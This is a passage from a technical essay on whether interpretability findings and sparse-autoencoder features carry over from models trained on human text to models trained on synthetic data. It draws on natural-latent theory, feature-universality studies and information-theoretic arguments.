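Wentworth and Lorell work through a less tidy case, in which the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A thousand flips determine the bias only to within about 0.03, so its exact value is not redundant. They therefore use a coarser quantity, the median flip, which is heads or tails, whichever came up more often. The two runs usually have the same median unless the bias is close to one half. Given one run, the average uncertainty about the other's median is 0.058 bits. Mediation is exact here, so the bound is $2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12$ bits. This is small compared with the one bit that the median carries, so the guarantee is useful.

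### A generator with only one coin

Suppose a teacher model has learned from records of both kinds of coin, but its prompt or sampling settings make it write only flips from the 70% kind. A student then learns only from the flips the teacher writes.

The two runs are now independent, whereas in the original records the first run gave one bit of information about the second. The kind of coin still satisfies mediation and redundancy, but only because it is now a constant, which carries zero bits, so the theorem is still true but no longer guarantees anything of interest.

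The difference shows up in the best prediction for the next flip:

| Flips so far | Chance of heads, both kinds of coin | Chance of heads, one kind only |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 3 heads in 10 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

A student trained on both kinds of coin has to infer which kind it is seeing from the flips so far, and a probe could probably find the result in its activations. A student trained on only one kind can store 0.7 as a fixed number in its weights and ignore the flips. Training doesn't require it to represent the kind of coin, so a probe taken from the older model will have nothing to detect. Tests on the generator's own records would not reveal this loss, because the student's predictions are perfect there.

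A less extreme generator can also cause trouble. If 1% of its records came from the 30% coin, the latent would carry only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so a guarantee to within 0.12 bits, like the one for the median, would hold trivially. The student would still gain a little from representing the latent, but much less than before.

Many variables in human text could become constant in synthetic text. For example, spelling convention is a redundant variable in human text because either half of a long essay usually shows whether its author uses British or American spelling. If a generator always uses American spelling, that variable is constant in the text it produces.

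Generators can also add natural latents. NVIDIA rephrased web pages with five different prompts, and if each prompt produces a recognisable format, the prompt can be inferred from either half of a rephrased page. A student model would benefit from representing which prompt was used, although this corresponds to nothing outside the data pipeline. In the discussion under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one commenter suggests that an unnatural abstraction can become natural if sufficiently influential agents use it. The person replying agrees and gives an example from biology. If only one tree were left on a ruined Earth, much of its DNA would predict nothing elsewhere, but while there are many related trees, their shared DNA is a useful summary. A generator that writes trillions of tokens of a training corpus is an extremely influential agent within that corpus.

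### How much the two models have to agree

The most important premise here is that Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of the observables. Two good models of the same human text will roughly agree, but a model of human text and a model of generated text may not. The theorem's error terms allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but the theorem assumes that the agreement is exact. For instance, the earlier generator that put exams and good-luck wishes together too rarely would break the premise for that pair.

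Wentworth and Lorell require Alice and Bob to agree only on the particular $X_1$ and $X_2$ over which the latent is natural, so the two can disagree about everything else. The guarantee could therefore hold for temperature and fail for good wishes in the same pair of models.

The proof also requires less than full agreement. To show that Bob's latent determines Alice's, it only needs the two parts to give the same value for Alice's latent in Bob's data, however often each value occurs. If a generator writes about cold places twice as often as people do, but describes each place consistently, the beginning and end of a passage still imply the same temperature. A student that explains the connection between them must therefore still contain the temperature. The concept is at risk only if the generator becomes inconsistent, so that a passage begins in deep snow and ends with people sunbathing,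 or if it stops varying the temperature, as with the single coin.

For each concept a researcher cares about, the useful questions are whether it still varies in the synthetic corpus and whether different parts of a document are still consistent about it.

### Nature or shared pressures

Some critics accept that models converge but doubt that the structure of the world is the reason. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two systems share concepts, this is almost entirely because the systems are alike. In one of its examples, a program plays a game on a grid of 36 black or white squares and scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. With unlimited memory, the program can handle each square separately, without any general concepts. If it has to be short, it will probably learn to distinguish the top half from the bottom half. If the scoring instead rewards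 a white border around a black centre, a short program will learn "border" and "centre", even though the grid is the same.

A defender replies in the discussion that differences in goals and constraints should stop mattering once systems become generally capable, and that it would count against the hypothesis if they didn't. That seems a fair answer to the grid game, which is so narrow that a program has no use for most concepts. But the defender also says that systems converge only if they deal with mostly the same environment, so the reply doesn't settle the case of synthetic data. The environment of a student model trained only on generated text is that text, and whether this is mostly the same environment depends on what the generator preserved.

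*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) develops the criticism into an alternative. It compares shared concepts to the similar body shapes that sharks and dolphins evolved independently because both had to swim fast. Squid also hunt in the sea, but their bodies are shaped differently because they never had a backbone. On this view, different learners arrive at the same concept when they have similar data and face similar pressures, above all the pressure to compress what they observe. This convergence can be real and useful but still disappear when the architecture, training method or data change.

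The post supports this with research on image classifiers. An ordinary classifier recognises apples in photographs as people do, but barely visible noise will make it classify an apple as a toaster with high confidence. Researchers then trained classifiers to give consistent answers for the same image at several resolutions. An attacker could fool these classifiers only by making changes that people could recognise, such as colouring an elephant green and adding spikes to turn it into a dinosaur. This training produced more human-like concepts, so the data alone had not determined which concepts the classifiers would learn. Li and colleagues' result with ResNets may be another example.

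The post distinguishes several layers of shared environment, from physics to human language. It predicts that even aliens would discover arithmetic and the idea of an object that persists over time, and that they would share our concepts of money, smiles and promises if they studied Earth or learned from human data. This suggests that concepts close to physics and mathematics should be the most likely to transfer to models trained on synthetic data. A concept such as a promise depends more on how people talk to each other, so it should transfer only to the extent that the generator reproduces those conversations.

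One reply under the post is that the pressures needed for convergence are close to universal, since almost any learner has to predict well and use time and memory efficiently. This is a good reason to expect convergence when only the architecture changes, but a much weaker one when the data change. The student that saw one kind of coin predicted its data as well as possible, and efficiency led it to drop the variable.

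Efficiency can also lead to different concepts when the environment stays the same, as another comment under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out. A learner with limited capacity must discard some information, and what it can discard depends on its aims. The same discussion gives an example of people who had the same ocean and the same kind of brain but different tools. Traditional Polynesian navigators track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to work out what this island was for, and some took it for an emergency harbour, although the island sometimes doesn't exist.

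A student model is trained to predict the generator's text. If its capacity is limited, it will keep the distinctions that most improve those predictions, which may not be the ones most useful for predicting human text.

### Why redundancy might protect a concept

Defenders of natural abstractions can still make a strong case that redundant latents are likely to survive imperfect copying, because by definition many parts of the data reveal them. Cold weather, for example, appears in human text alongside snow, gloves, burst pipes, late trains and heating bills. A teacher model that has learned these connections will reproduce most of them when it writes about winter. The concept of cold would disappear from the synthetic corpus only if the teacher got all of these connections wrong or left them out.

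This protection can be strong. Suppose a generator garbles each clue about a fact with probability 0.3, and a student follows the majority of clues. With one clue, the student is wrong 30% of the time. With 11 clues, it is wrong about 8% of the time, and with 101, less than one time in 50,000. Details that appear only once, which were never natural abstractions, lack this protection.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. More text does not correct a mistake that its source makes consistently, as with the captions in Kutlu's study. The single coin is the extreme case, since all 2,000 flips agree and none gives any information about the other kind of coin.

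Even so, the reply makes it plausible that many concepts will survive, and it suggests which ones. Weather, subject and location vary between documents even when one model writes them all, particularly when it rephrases web pages. Dialect, mood and level of education vary across millions of human authors, but a single model with a few prompts may hold them nearly constant. If this is right, features that track what a text is about should transfer better than features that track who wrote it. The good-wishes feature is somewhere in between. In machine-written letters, some recipients are ill and others are about to travel, so a student model still has a reason to represent what the writer wishes them. The "good luck" at the end of a coding exercise is closer to the single-coin case because it varies little.

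## Features and circuits found in many models as a reason to expect transfer

The theorem about natural latents gives conditions under which two models must share a concept, but it doesn't show whether any two real models do. Researchers can check this more directly by looking for the same features and circuits in different networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed, as a speculative claim called universality, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks".

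Universality bears more directly on interpretability than the similarity of whole representations, because a finding is usually about one feature or circuit. In the earlier five-text example, two models had a neighbour score of 0.8 but completely different neighbours for "good luck". If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, Olah and colleagues expect that researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year. They also allow for a middle case, where some lessons transfer and others have to be learned again.

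### What counts as the same feature

Olah and colleagues worked mainly on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of their best-understood features is a curve detector, which responds to a curved edge at one orientation. The images they generated to activate it as strongly as possible contained curves. When they rotated a curve far enough, the detector stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation responded instead. They could read the detector's circuit from the weights. At each point along the curve, earlier detectors for similar orientations excite it and detectors for opposite orientations inhibit it. When the researchers set all the weights by hand according to this explanation, the resulting detector behaved much like the original.

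Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, instead of the usual ImageNet. The two datasets come from different sources, but both consist of photographs. Olah and colleagues described this evidence as anecdotal, and it covers only a couple of simple visual features.

Olah and colleagues also explained why correlated features are not enough to establish universality. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will often respond to the same photographs, even though they detect different things. Similarly, one language model's feature for good wishes and another's feature for the last line of a friendly email would both fire on many emails. The researchers would want to work out what several features do in each model, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them across several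 layers.

### Pairing features across language models

Comparisons of language models have relied more on correlation, because they involve thousands of features at once. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAE dictionaries in two steps. A dictionary has no natural order, so they first had to work out which entries correspond. They ran both models on the same web text and recorded the strength $z_i^A(t)$ of each feature $i$ in model A, and $z_j^B(t)$ of each feature $j$ in model B, on every token $t$. They then paired each feature in A with the one in B whose strength rose and fell with it most closely:

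$$\pi(i) = \arg\max_j \; \mathrm{corr}_t\big(z_i^A(t),\, z_j^B(t)\big).$$

They discarded pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, pairs whose features shared none of their five strongest tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs usually remained.

The second step compares how the paired features' directions are arranged in each dictionary, using two measures. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main axes of variation, finds the combinations of axes that correlate best between the two sets, and averages those correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two features in one dictionary and checks whether the distances between their partners come in the same order. If the feature for good wishes lies closer to the feature for illness than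 to the one for chemistry in one model, their partners should show the same pattern in the other. Rotating a dictionary changes neither score. Lan and colleagues paired the features at random as a baseline.

| Models compared by Lan and colleagues | Layers | Pairs kept | SVCCA (random pairs) | RSA (random pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 11 and 21 | 10–30% | 0.70 (0.009) | 0.195 (0.0004) |
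| Gemma-1-2B and its chat version | 12 and 12 | about 50% | 0.84 (0.008) | 0.25 (0.0004) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 25 and 25 | 7% | 0.3 | not reported |

The scores are far above the baseline and are generally highest in the middle layers. The low RSA scores suggest that the dictionaries share their main axes much more than the exact distances between individual features.

Some groups of related features also matched. For 24 features about emotions in two small Pythia models, the SVCCA score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 after the researchers shuffled the pairs within the group. Features about countries matched less closely in the two generations of Gemma, where the score of 0.39 was not significantly above the average of 0.17 after shuffling.

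To test whether an SAE could find matching features in any network that processes the same text, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs from a trained Pythia model with SAEs from a copy with randomised weights. They found very little similarity, and only about 1% of pairs survived filtering. However, they trained these SAEs on relatively little text, and with SAEs of that quality, only 2–4% of pairs survived even between trained models. The low similarity scores are therefore better evidence than the low number of pairs.

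The score of 0.70 applies only to the features that survived filtering, so it shows that two models arrange their shared features similarly, but not that they share most of their features. The Gemma comparisons also used only 22,500 tokens of web text. A feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens would appear about twice in that sample, and a feature for the end of a machine-written coding exercise might not appear at all.

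### One dictionary for several models

A more ambitious approach is to train one dictionary for several models from the start, as *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did for Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. These models come from four developers and split text into tokens differently. They share the dictionary's 32,768 entries, but each model has its own encoder, which turns activations into strengths for the entries, and its own decoder, which turns the strengths back into activations.

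Training begins by cutting a text into short spans that end at the same place for all four models. For each span, model $m$'s encoder computes a list of strengths $a_m$, and a joint vote selects the 128 entries that will be active:

$$I = \mathrm{Top}_{128}\left(\sum_{m=1}^{4} \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right).$$

Dividing by the length $\lVert a_m \rVert$ stops a model with large activations from dominating the selection of dictionary entries. In half of the training steps, the selection uses only one randomly chosen model's activations, so that the finished dictionary works without the other three models. Each decoder must reconstruct its own model's activations from that model's strengths, and also from the other models' strengths.

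With entries selected separately for each model, the shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 83.1% for four separate SAEs. Of the 13,570 entries used by at least one model on more than 0.1% of tokens, 10,776 (79%) were used by all four models and 1,144 by only one. The median correlation between an entry's strengths in two models was 0.79, compared with about 0.45 for the best matches between separately trained SAEs.

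Part of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards the models for using the same entries. In a smaller experiment, Ognev and colleagues stopped requiring each model's strengths to rebuild the other models' activations, and the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. They also tried the method on artificial activations that contained 512 known concepts. When the artificial models shared these concepts, the shared dictionary recovered them as well as separate SAEs did, but it failed in a control where nothing was shared. This suggests that the method can't produce a common set of concepts when the models share none.

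Their test with new models is closer to what an interpretability researcher would need. They froze the dictionary and its labels, then trained only an encoder and decoder for each model that hadn't been used to build the dictionary. Qwen3.5-2B replaces standard attention with a kind that needs less compute in three of every four blocks, but the frozen dictionary explained 97% as much variance as an SAE trained specifically for that model. For Hunyuan-1.8B, from Tencent, it explained slightly more than the dedicated SAE. So a dictionary can transfer to a different architecture if researchers train a new encoder and decoder for it.

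The labels transferred fairly well too. Ognev and colleagues had 90 entries labelled separately from each model's strongest examples, without showing the labeller the other models' labels. For 88 entries, all four labels described the same concept. But they chose these entries partly because many models used them and their strengths correlated across models, so agreement is probably lower for ordinary entries. In a broader sample of 100 entries, the automatic labels were often poor, and only about 11% of label-model pairs met a strict standard of clarity, similar to the 4–10% for separate SAEs.

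The entries' effects on the models matched less closely. The researchers added the same entry's direction to two models' activations and compared the 30 words it promoted most in each. The overlap was typically 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched entries. This understates the agreement because translations don't count as matches. For example, an entry for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the Chinese equivalents in Qwen.

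They also tried steering, which means adding a feature's direction while a model writes to change what it writes about. Steering with 12 labelled entries at a natural strength raised the share of texts containing the concept by 16–22 percentage points, and the writing stayed about as coherent. Doubling the strength raised the effect to 30–42 points but made the writing less coherent. Random entries had almost no effect. At the doubled strength, features for rock layers and for writing in capitals worked in all four models, and those for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Features for month names and citation years did not work at any strength, which shows that a feature that detects a word does not necessarily make the model write it.

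These results support reusing labels more than reusing circuits, because two models can represent the same concept and still use it differently. Ognev and colleagues describe the functional agreement as partial, and they did not trace the computations that connect the features. Their test on Qwen3.5 supports shared features across architectures but leaves open Olah and colleagues' stronger claim about shared circuits.

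### From a base model to a chat model

Developers usually make a chat model by training a base model further, so transfer between the two should be easier. Lan and colleagues kept about half the feature pairs between Gemma-1-2B and its chat version, more than in their comparisons of separately trained models. For Gemma-2-9B and its chat version, they kept only about 22% on average. They cite studies by Kissane and others and by Kutsyk and others, which found that SAE features can transfer from base models to fine-tuned ones.

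SharedSAE gives a similar result for one chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose base model was among the four used to build the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues kept the dictionary frozen and trained a new encoder and decoder for the chat model. The dictionary explained as much of the variance in the chat model's activations as a dedicated SAE did. This shows that the entries and their labels can carry over, but not that the base model's SAE would work unchanged.

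A chat model starts with the base model's weights, and so with its features and circuits. A successor trained from scratch on a teacher's text doesn't start with the teacher's weights, and even a lineage that keeps its weights might change a lot over several rounds. Only 7% of pairs survived in the comparison between Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, which may mean that transfer can be weak even between closely related models. However, the comparison covered one late layer, where scores were generally lower, and the two SAEs had different designs and sizes.

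### The same model can give different features

All of these comparisons treat an SAE's entries as the model's features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this assumption by training SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random initial weights. They paired the entries of two SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity between partners. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder direction and pairing by decoder direction both matched it with the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

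SAE dictionaries of about 131,000 entries trained on one part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Dictionaries of about 33,000 entries trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to understand. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE fired on fragments of longer words.

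The overlap depends on how researchers train the SAE. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. An older SAE design, which penalises active entries instead of allowing a fixed number, was more stable than the newer TopK design. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a definitive list of the features the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, similarly reports that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across seeds, although broader clusters of meaning may be more consistent.

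This weakens the case for transfer, but it also makes failures to transfer harder to interpret. If a researcher can't find the good-wishes feature in a successor's dictionary, the successor may have lost the concept, or the SAE may have divided up its activations differently. A fair comparison needs a baseline from two SAEs on the same model. Ognev and colleagues report a median correlation of 0.77 between the best matches for two SAEs trained on Qwen3 with different seeds, compared with about 0.45 for SAEs on different models. Random seeds therefore seem to account for some but not all of the disagreement between models, although this baseline comes from a single pair of seeds.

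Two SAEs can also reconstruct a model's activations about equally well and still have few matching features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data used to train an SAE and compared the results with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features matched under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data makes the features converge if, among other conditions, the training objective has only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its entries. If several dictionaries are equally good, data alone can't determine which one an SAE learns.

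Changes to SAE training can make features more consistent across seeds. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on large weights when training SAEs on Pythia-70M. The share of live features that matched strictly across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, and steering worked about twice as often. But the penalty also left roughly 90% of the dictionary entries unused. In one setting, the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of matching features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller gain than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size.

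### Stable spaces behind unstable features

The best reply to the finding about seeds is that an SAE can find the right region of a model's activations but divide it up differently each time. Suppose one SAE has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and a second SAE finds these directions instead:

$$e_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad e_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2), \qquad e_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2).$$

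The new directions are at right angles to one another and span the same space as the original three, but none has a cosine above 0.67 with any of the originals. Under the 0.7 rule, the two SAEs share no features, even though they capture exactly the same information.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their seed and measured how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The average rate was about 75%, much higher than the 30% for Llama 3 8B, but the studies differ in model, dictionary size and matching rule. The directions of the unstable features were concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space that was largely the same across seeds.

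The unstable features also mattered less. Because they fire less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable features, and this still did less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction. Automatic descriptions of unstable features often referred to word fragments, while those of stable features more often referred to phrases and broader meanings. If this holds in larger models, the features researchers most want to reuse are also the most likely to be reproducible.

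This reply helps with probes, which can use any direction in the stable space, however an SAE divides it. It helps less with labels, because each label belongs to a particular direction, and the labels for the three axes above would not describe $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$. A feature with a small average effect on prediction may still matter for safety, because a dangerous behaviour may be rare. The 96 SAEs also all came from one model, so their agreement can't show that a different model would have the same space.

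The text used to train the SAE may matter too. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Cho and others, who argue that outside text can be partly unfamiliar to a model and found that SAEs were more stable across seeds when trained on text the model had generated. An SAE trained on ordinary web text might therefore give a misleadingly poor match for a successor trained mostly on synthetic data.

### What the compared models had learned from

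These studies are good evidence that separately trained language models can share many features. They are much weaker evidence that models would still share those features if one were trained on synthetic text instead of human writing. The Pythia models in Lan and colleagues' study were all trained on the same corpus, the Pile. The other pairs also came from the same family, Gemma with Gemma and Llama with Llama, partly because the method needs models that split text into the same tokens. Related models from one developer probably share much of their training data.

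SharedSAE covers four models from different developers, but all four learned largely from web text, and Ognev and colleagues did not compare their training corpora. They trained the dictionary on one collection of web pages, then repeated their measurements on Wikipedia. The median correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.72, and they concluded that sharedness is "a property of the models, not of the shared training text". The test shows that the agreement was not peculiar to the text used to build the dictionary, but it cannot show that shared features are independent of the data source, because the language models' own training data overlap.

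Qwen3 provides a little more evidence, since trillions of its training tokens were synthetic. When Ognev and colleagues built a dictionary from the other three models and then attached Qwen3 to it, the dictionary explained about 97% as much variance as Qwen3's own SAE. When they held out each of the other models instead, the figures were between about 97% and 98%. So a large amount of synthetic text, mixed with human text, does not seem to have given Qwen3 a very different set of common features. But the researchers made this comparison on filtered web pages, where any features Qwen3 had developed specifically for machine-written text would probably have fired rarely.

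## The opposing view: a model converges on whatever generates its data

The four models behind SharedSAE all learned largely from human text, so they may have common features because they describe the same world or because they learned from the same kind of writing. On the opposing view, a language model in training converges on the process that produced its corpus, and on the world only as far as that process reflects it.

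### What the training loss rewards

Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the generator writes text $x$, and $p(x)$ the probability that the student assigns to it. Next-token losses add up to a loss for the whole text, and training lowers its average over the generator's texts. This average is the *cross-entropy*, which has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[-\log_2 p(x)\right] = \underbrace{H(q)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\Vert\, p)}_{\text{divergence}}.$$

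The entropy measures how unpredictable the generator is, and nothing the student learns can change it. The divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the generator's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $p = q$. The formula includes only the generator's and student's probabilities, with no term for the world.

Suppose the K2 Team had left "Good luck!" at the end of 73% of its programming exercises, and that human authors end exercises this way 2% of the time (the second figure is invented). A student that predicted the phrase with probability 0.02 would match human authors, but its average loss at that point would be 4.13 bits. Predicting 0.73 would reduce the loss to 0.84 bits, the minimum possible, which equals the entropy. The student would therefore incur 3.29 extra bits of loss for matching human authors instead of the generator, and more training on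 the same corpus would keep pushing its prediction toward 0.73.

This argument concerns predictions, and two networks can make the same predictions with different internal variables. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) examined the internal variables in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on sequences from artificial processes that move at random between hidden states and emit symbols. An ideal observer who knew the rules but not the current state would assign a probability to each state and update these probabilities after every symbol. For one process with three hidden states, the probabilities form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64 activations to the ideal probabilities and recovered the same fractal. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled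 which probabilities belonged to which sequence.

The symbols from that process described nothing in the world, but the transformer still represented the process's hidden states because they help to predict the symbols. If the result extends to large models, a student will tend to represent the hidden states of the teacher that generated its data, including the prompt and whatever the teacher computes before it outputs a word.

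### How much about the world can reach the student

The position also has an information-theoretic argument. Write $W$ for the world, $H$ for human text, $T$ for the teacher, $G$ for the generated text and $S$ for the student:

$$W \to H \to T \to G \to S.$$

The arrows mean that each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. The mutual information $I(W;T)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the teacher reduces uncertainty about the world. The *data-processing inequality* states that this quantity can't grow along the chain:

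$$I(W;S) \le I(W;G) \le I(W;T) \le I(W;H).$$

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof, which for the last inequality counts the information in $H$ and $T$ together in two ways:

$$I(W;H) + I(W;T \mid H) = I(W;T) + I(W;H \mid T).$$

The teacher $T$ learned about the world $W$ only from human text $H$, so $I(W;T \mid H) = 0$. The chain rule then gives $I(W;H) = I(W;T) + I(W;H \mid T)$. The last term can't be negative, so $I(W;T)$ is at most $I(W;H)$. Random sampling doesn't raise this limit, because the random numbers carry no information about the world. The same limit applies if the student becomes the next teacher.

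This bound applies in full only to a student trained solely on what a teacher writes unaided, and most real pipelines don't work that way. When a teacher rephrases a web page about glaciers, the page is in the prompt, so the new text can contain facts that the teacher never learned. A student that also trains on human text has a direct link to $H$.

A checker that consults the world adds a second path. If $C$ stands for its verdicts, then

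$$I(W;S) \le I(W;T,C) = I(W;T) + I(W;C \mid T).$$

The last term is the information the verdicts add to what the teacher already contained. If a teacher gives two melting points for a compound equally often, and a laboratory measurement rules one out, the accepted texts carry one bit that the teacher lacked. Each accept-or-reject verdict can add at most one bit, but a large pipeline might produce millions of them.

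The checker has to draw on something other than the model it is checking. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) lists known answers, tests a computer can run, and judgments from a more capable model as possible sources. Li, Sun and Deng also accept a fixed rubric or evaluator, but not one that changes with the student. When they repeatedly trained a judge on its own earlier verdicts, without any outside standard, it accepted fewer and fewer of the same responses until it rejected nearly all of them.

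A checker can also be mistaken. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a regression model that generates data, discards the points a checker rejects, and retrains on the rest. Its estimates can improve at first, but in the long run they converge on the centre of the checker's assumptions, whether or not these are correct. The early gains can be large. In an experiment with handwritten digits, an image model that began with only 500 real examples improved over 40 filtered rounds until its digits looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000. The long-run result fits the opposing view well, because the model converges on the generator and filter together, and the filter is part of what generates its data.

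### How a distinction can disappear

A houseplant may wilt because its soil is dry or because its roots have rotted. Suppose the two causes are equally common, and watering revives the plant with probability 0.9 if the soil is dry and 0.1 if the roots are rotten. Each text describes a wilted plant, mentions that someone watered it, and ends with whether it recovered.

A model that ignores the cause faces one full bit of uncertainty about the ending. A model that works out the cause, perhaps because the pot "smelled sour", faces only 0.469 bits. The difference is the mutual information between the cause $C$ and the outcome $Y$:

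$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C) = 1 - 0.469 = 0.531 \text{ bits}.$$

So human text carries 0.531 bits about which cause is present, and a model trained on it lowers its loss by that amount per ending if it represents the cause. Now suppose a teacher has learned the difference only partly, or not at all:

| Source of the text | Recovery, dry soil | Recovery, rotten roots | Recovery overall | Information about the cause |
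|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.531 bits |
| Teacher that blurs the difference | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.119 bits |
| Teacher that ignores it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

Halving the gap between the two recovery rates removes more than three quarters of the information. With the last teacher, the distinction does not help the student predict recovery. A developer who checked only the overall recovery rate would not notice the change, because that rate stays at one half. The cause still varies from text to text, unlike the coin in the earlier example, which had become a constant.

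The student may still keep the distinction if it affects what the teacher writes later, for example if the teacher goes on to recommend a new pot for rotten roots and a watering schedule for dry soil. Shai and colleagues tested a process in which two random bits determine a third, so that some histories give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the transformer's activations followed the ideal observer's full beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much more closely than they followed next-symbol predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The distinction is therefore at risk only if nothing the teacher writes later depends on it.

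Even then, a probe for the cause might succeed on a student model that doesn't use that cause, because the early layers represent words, and "dry" and "rotten" are different words.

### What a student may represent instead

A model trained on synthetic text would find it useful to represent anything that affects the generator's next word. This includes the prompt, such as which of NVIDIA's five rephrasing prompts was used, and, if several generators produced the corpus, which one wrote the passage.

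The student is also trained to reproduce the teacher's consistent errors. If a teacher always dates a certain treaty ten years too late, the student's loss is lowest when it gives the same wrong date. If a researcher matches a feature for true statements in an older model to one in the student, the student's feature might actually track what the teacher would assert. The two features would agree wherever the teacher is right, so the researcher could tell them apart only by testing them on the teacher's mistakes. A teacher's habits might even pass to the student through data that seem unrelated to them. *Imprinting* (2026) tests this using correct answers to ordinary reasoning questions.

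### Features that pick out machine-written text

Language models already represent many signs of a machine author. In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) tested individual SAE features of Gemma-2-2B as detectors of machine-written text. One feature that tracked repetition detected text from GPT-3.5 and later models almost perfectly. Others responded to long-winded introductions or, in Wikipedia-style articles, to invented facts. Detection was harder in student essays and reviews, and Kuznetsov and colleagues concluded that a more personal, less formal prompt can hide many of the signs.

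Two of the most general features in Kuznetsov and colleagues' study already had labels on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. One label referred to mathematical expressions and the other to diabetes. Looking at human and machine text together, Kuznetsov and colleagues linked the first feature to excessive complexity and the second to assertive claims. The model was the same in both cases, so a label can prove too narrow when the texts change, even before anyone trains a successor model.

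In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) combined many features from existing SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, training only a simple classifier on top. Given one machine text and one human text, the classifier scored the machine text higher 94% to 97% of the time, depending on the test set. Some of the features were very specific. In a version of the model they had tuned to detect machine-written peer reviews, one feature responded to double colons after bold headings and fired on 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 from GPT-4o. But the untuned model's top features mostly tracked subject matter, such as web-page code and software licences, so part of its accuracy probably came from differences in topic.

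Whether models have a general concept of machine authorship is less clear. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that a linear boundary separates human and machine text in Llama-3-8B from about the sixth layer onward. Probes performed well with 10 to 100 examples, and probes trained on different datasets had similar directions. A text's probe score also rose with the amount of AI editing.

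In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) got a different result with German texts and six families of open models. Probes worked well within each type of text, but classifiers using only word frequencies did as well or better. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe trained on newspaper articles tended to rank short chat messages backwards, scoring the human ones as more machine-like. The corpora were small, and some of the machine-written chats imitated particular students, which may explain part of the disagreement. Still, much of what these probes detect seems to be ordinary vocabulary and style.

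A general feature for detecting machine-written text would be of little use to a student trained entirely on synthetic text, because all of its training data is machine-written. Quaremba and colleagues also found that machine text occupies fewer dimensions of the activation space than human text. This suggests that a student might need fewer distinctions, but the finding only shows how a model trained largely on human text represents machine text.

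### Human text is a filtered source too

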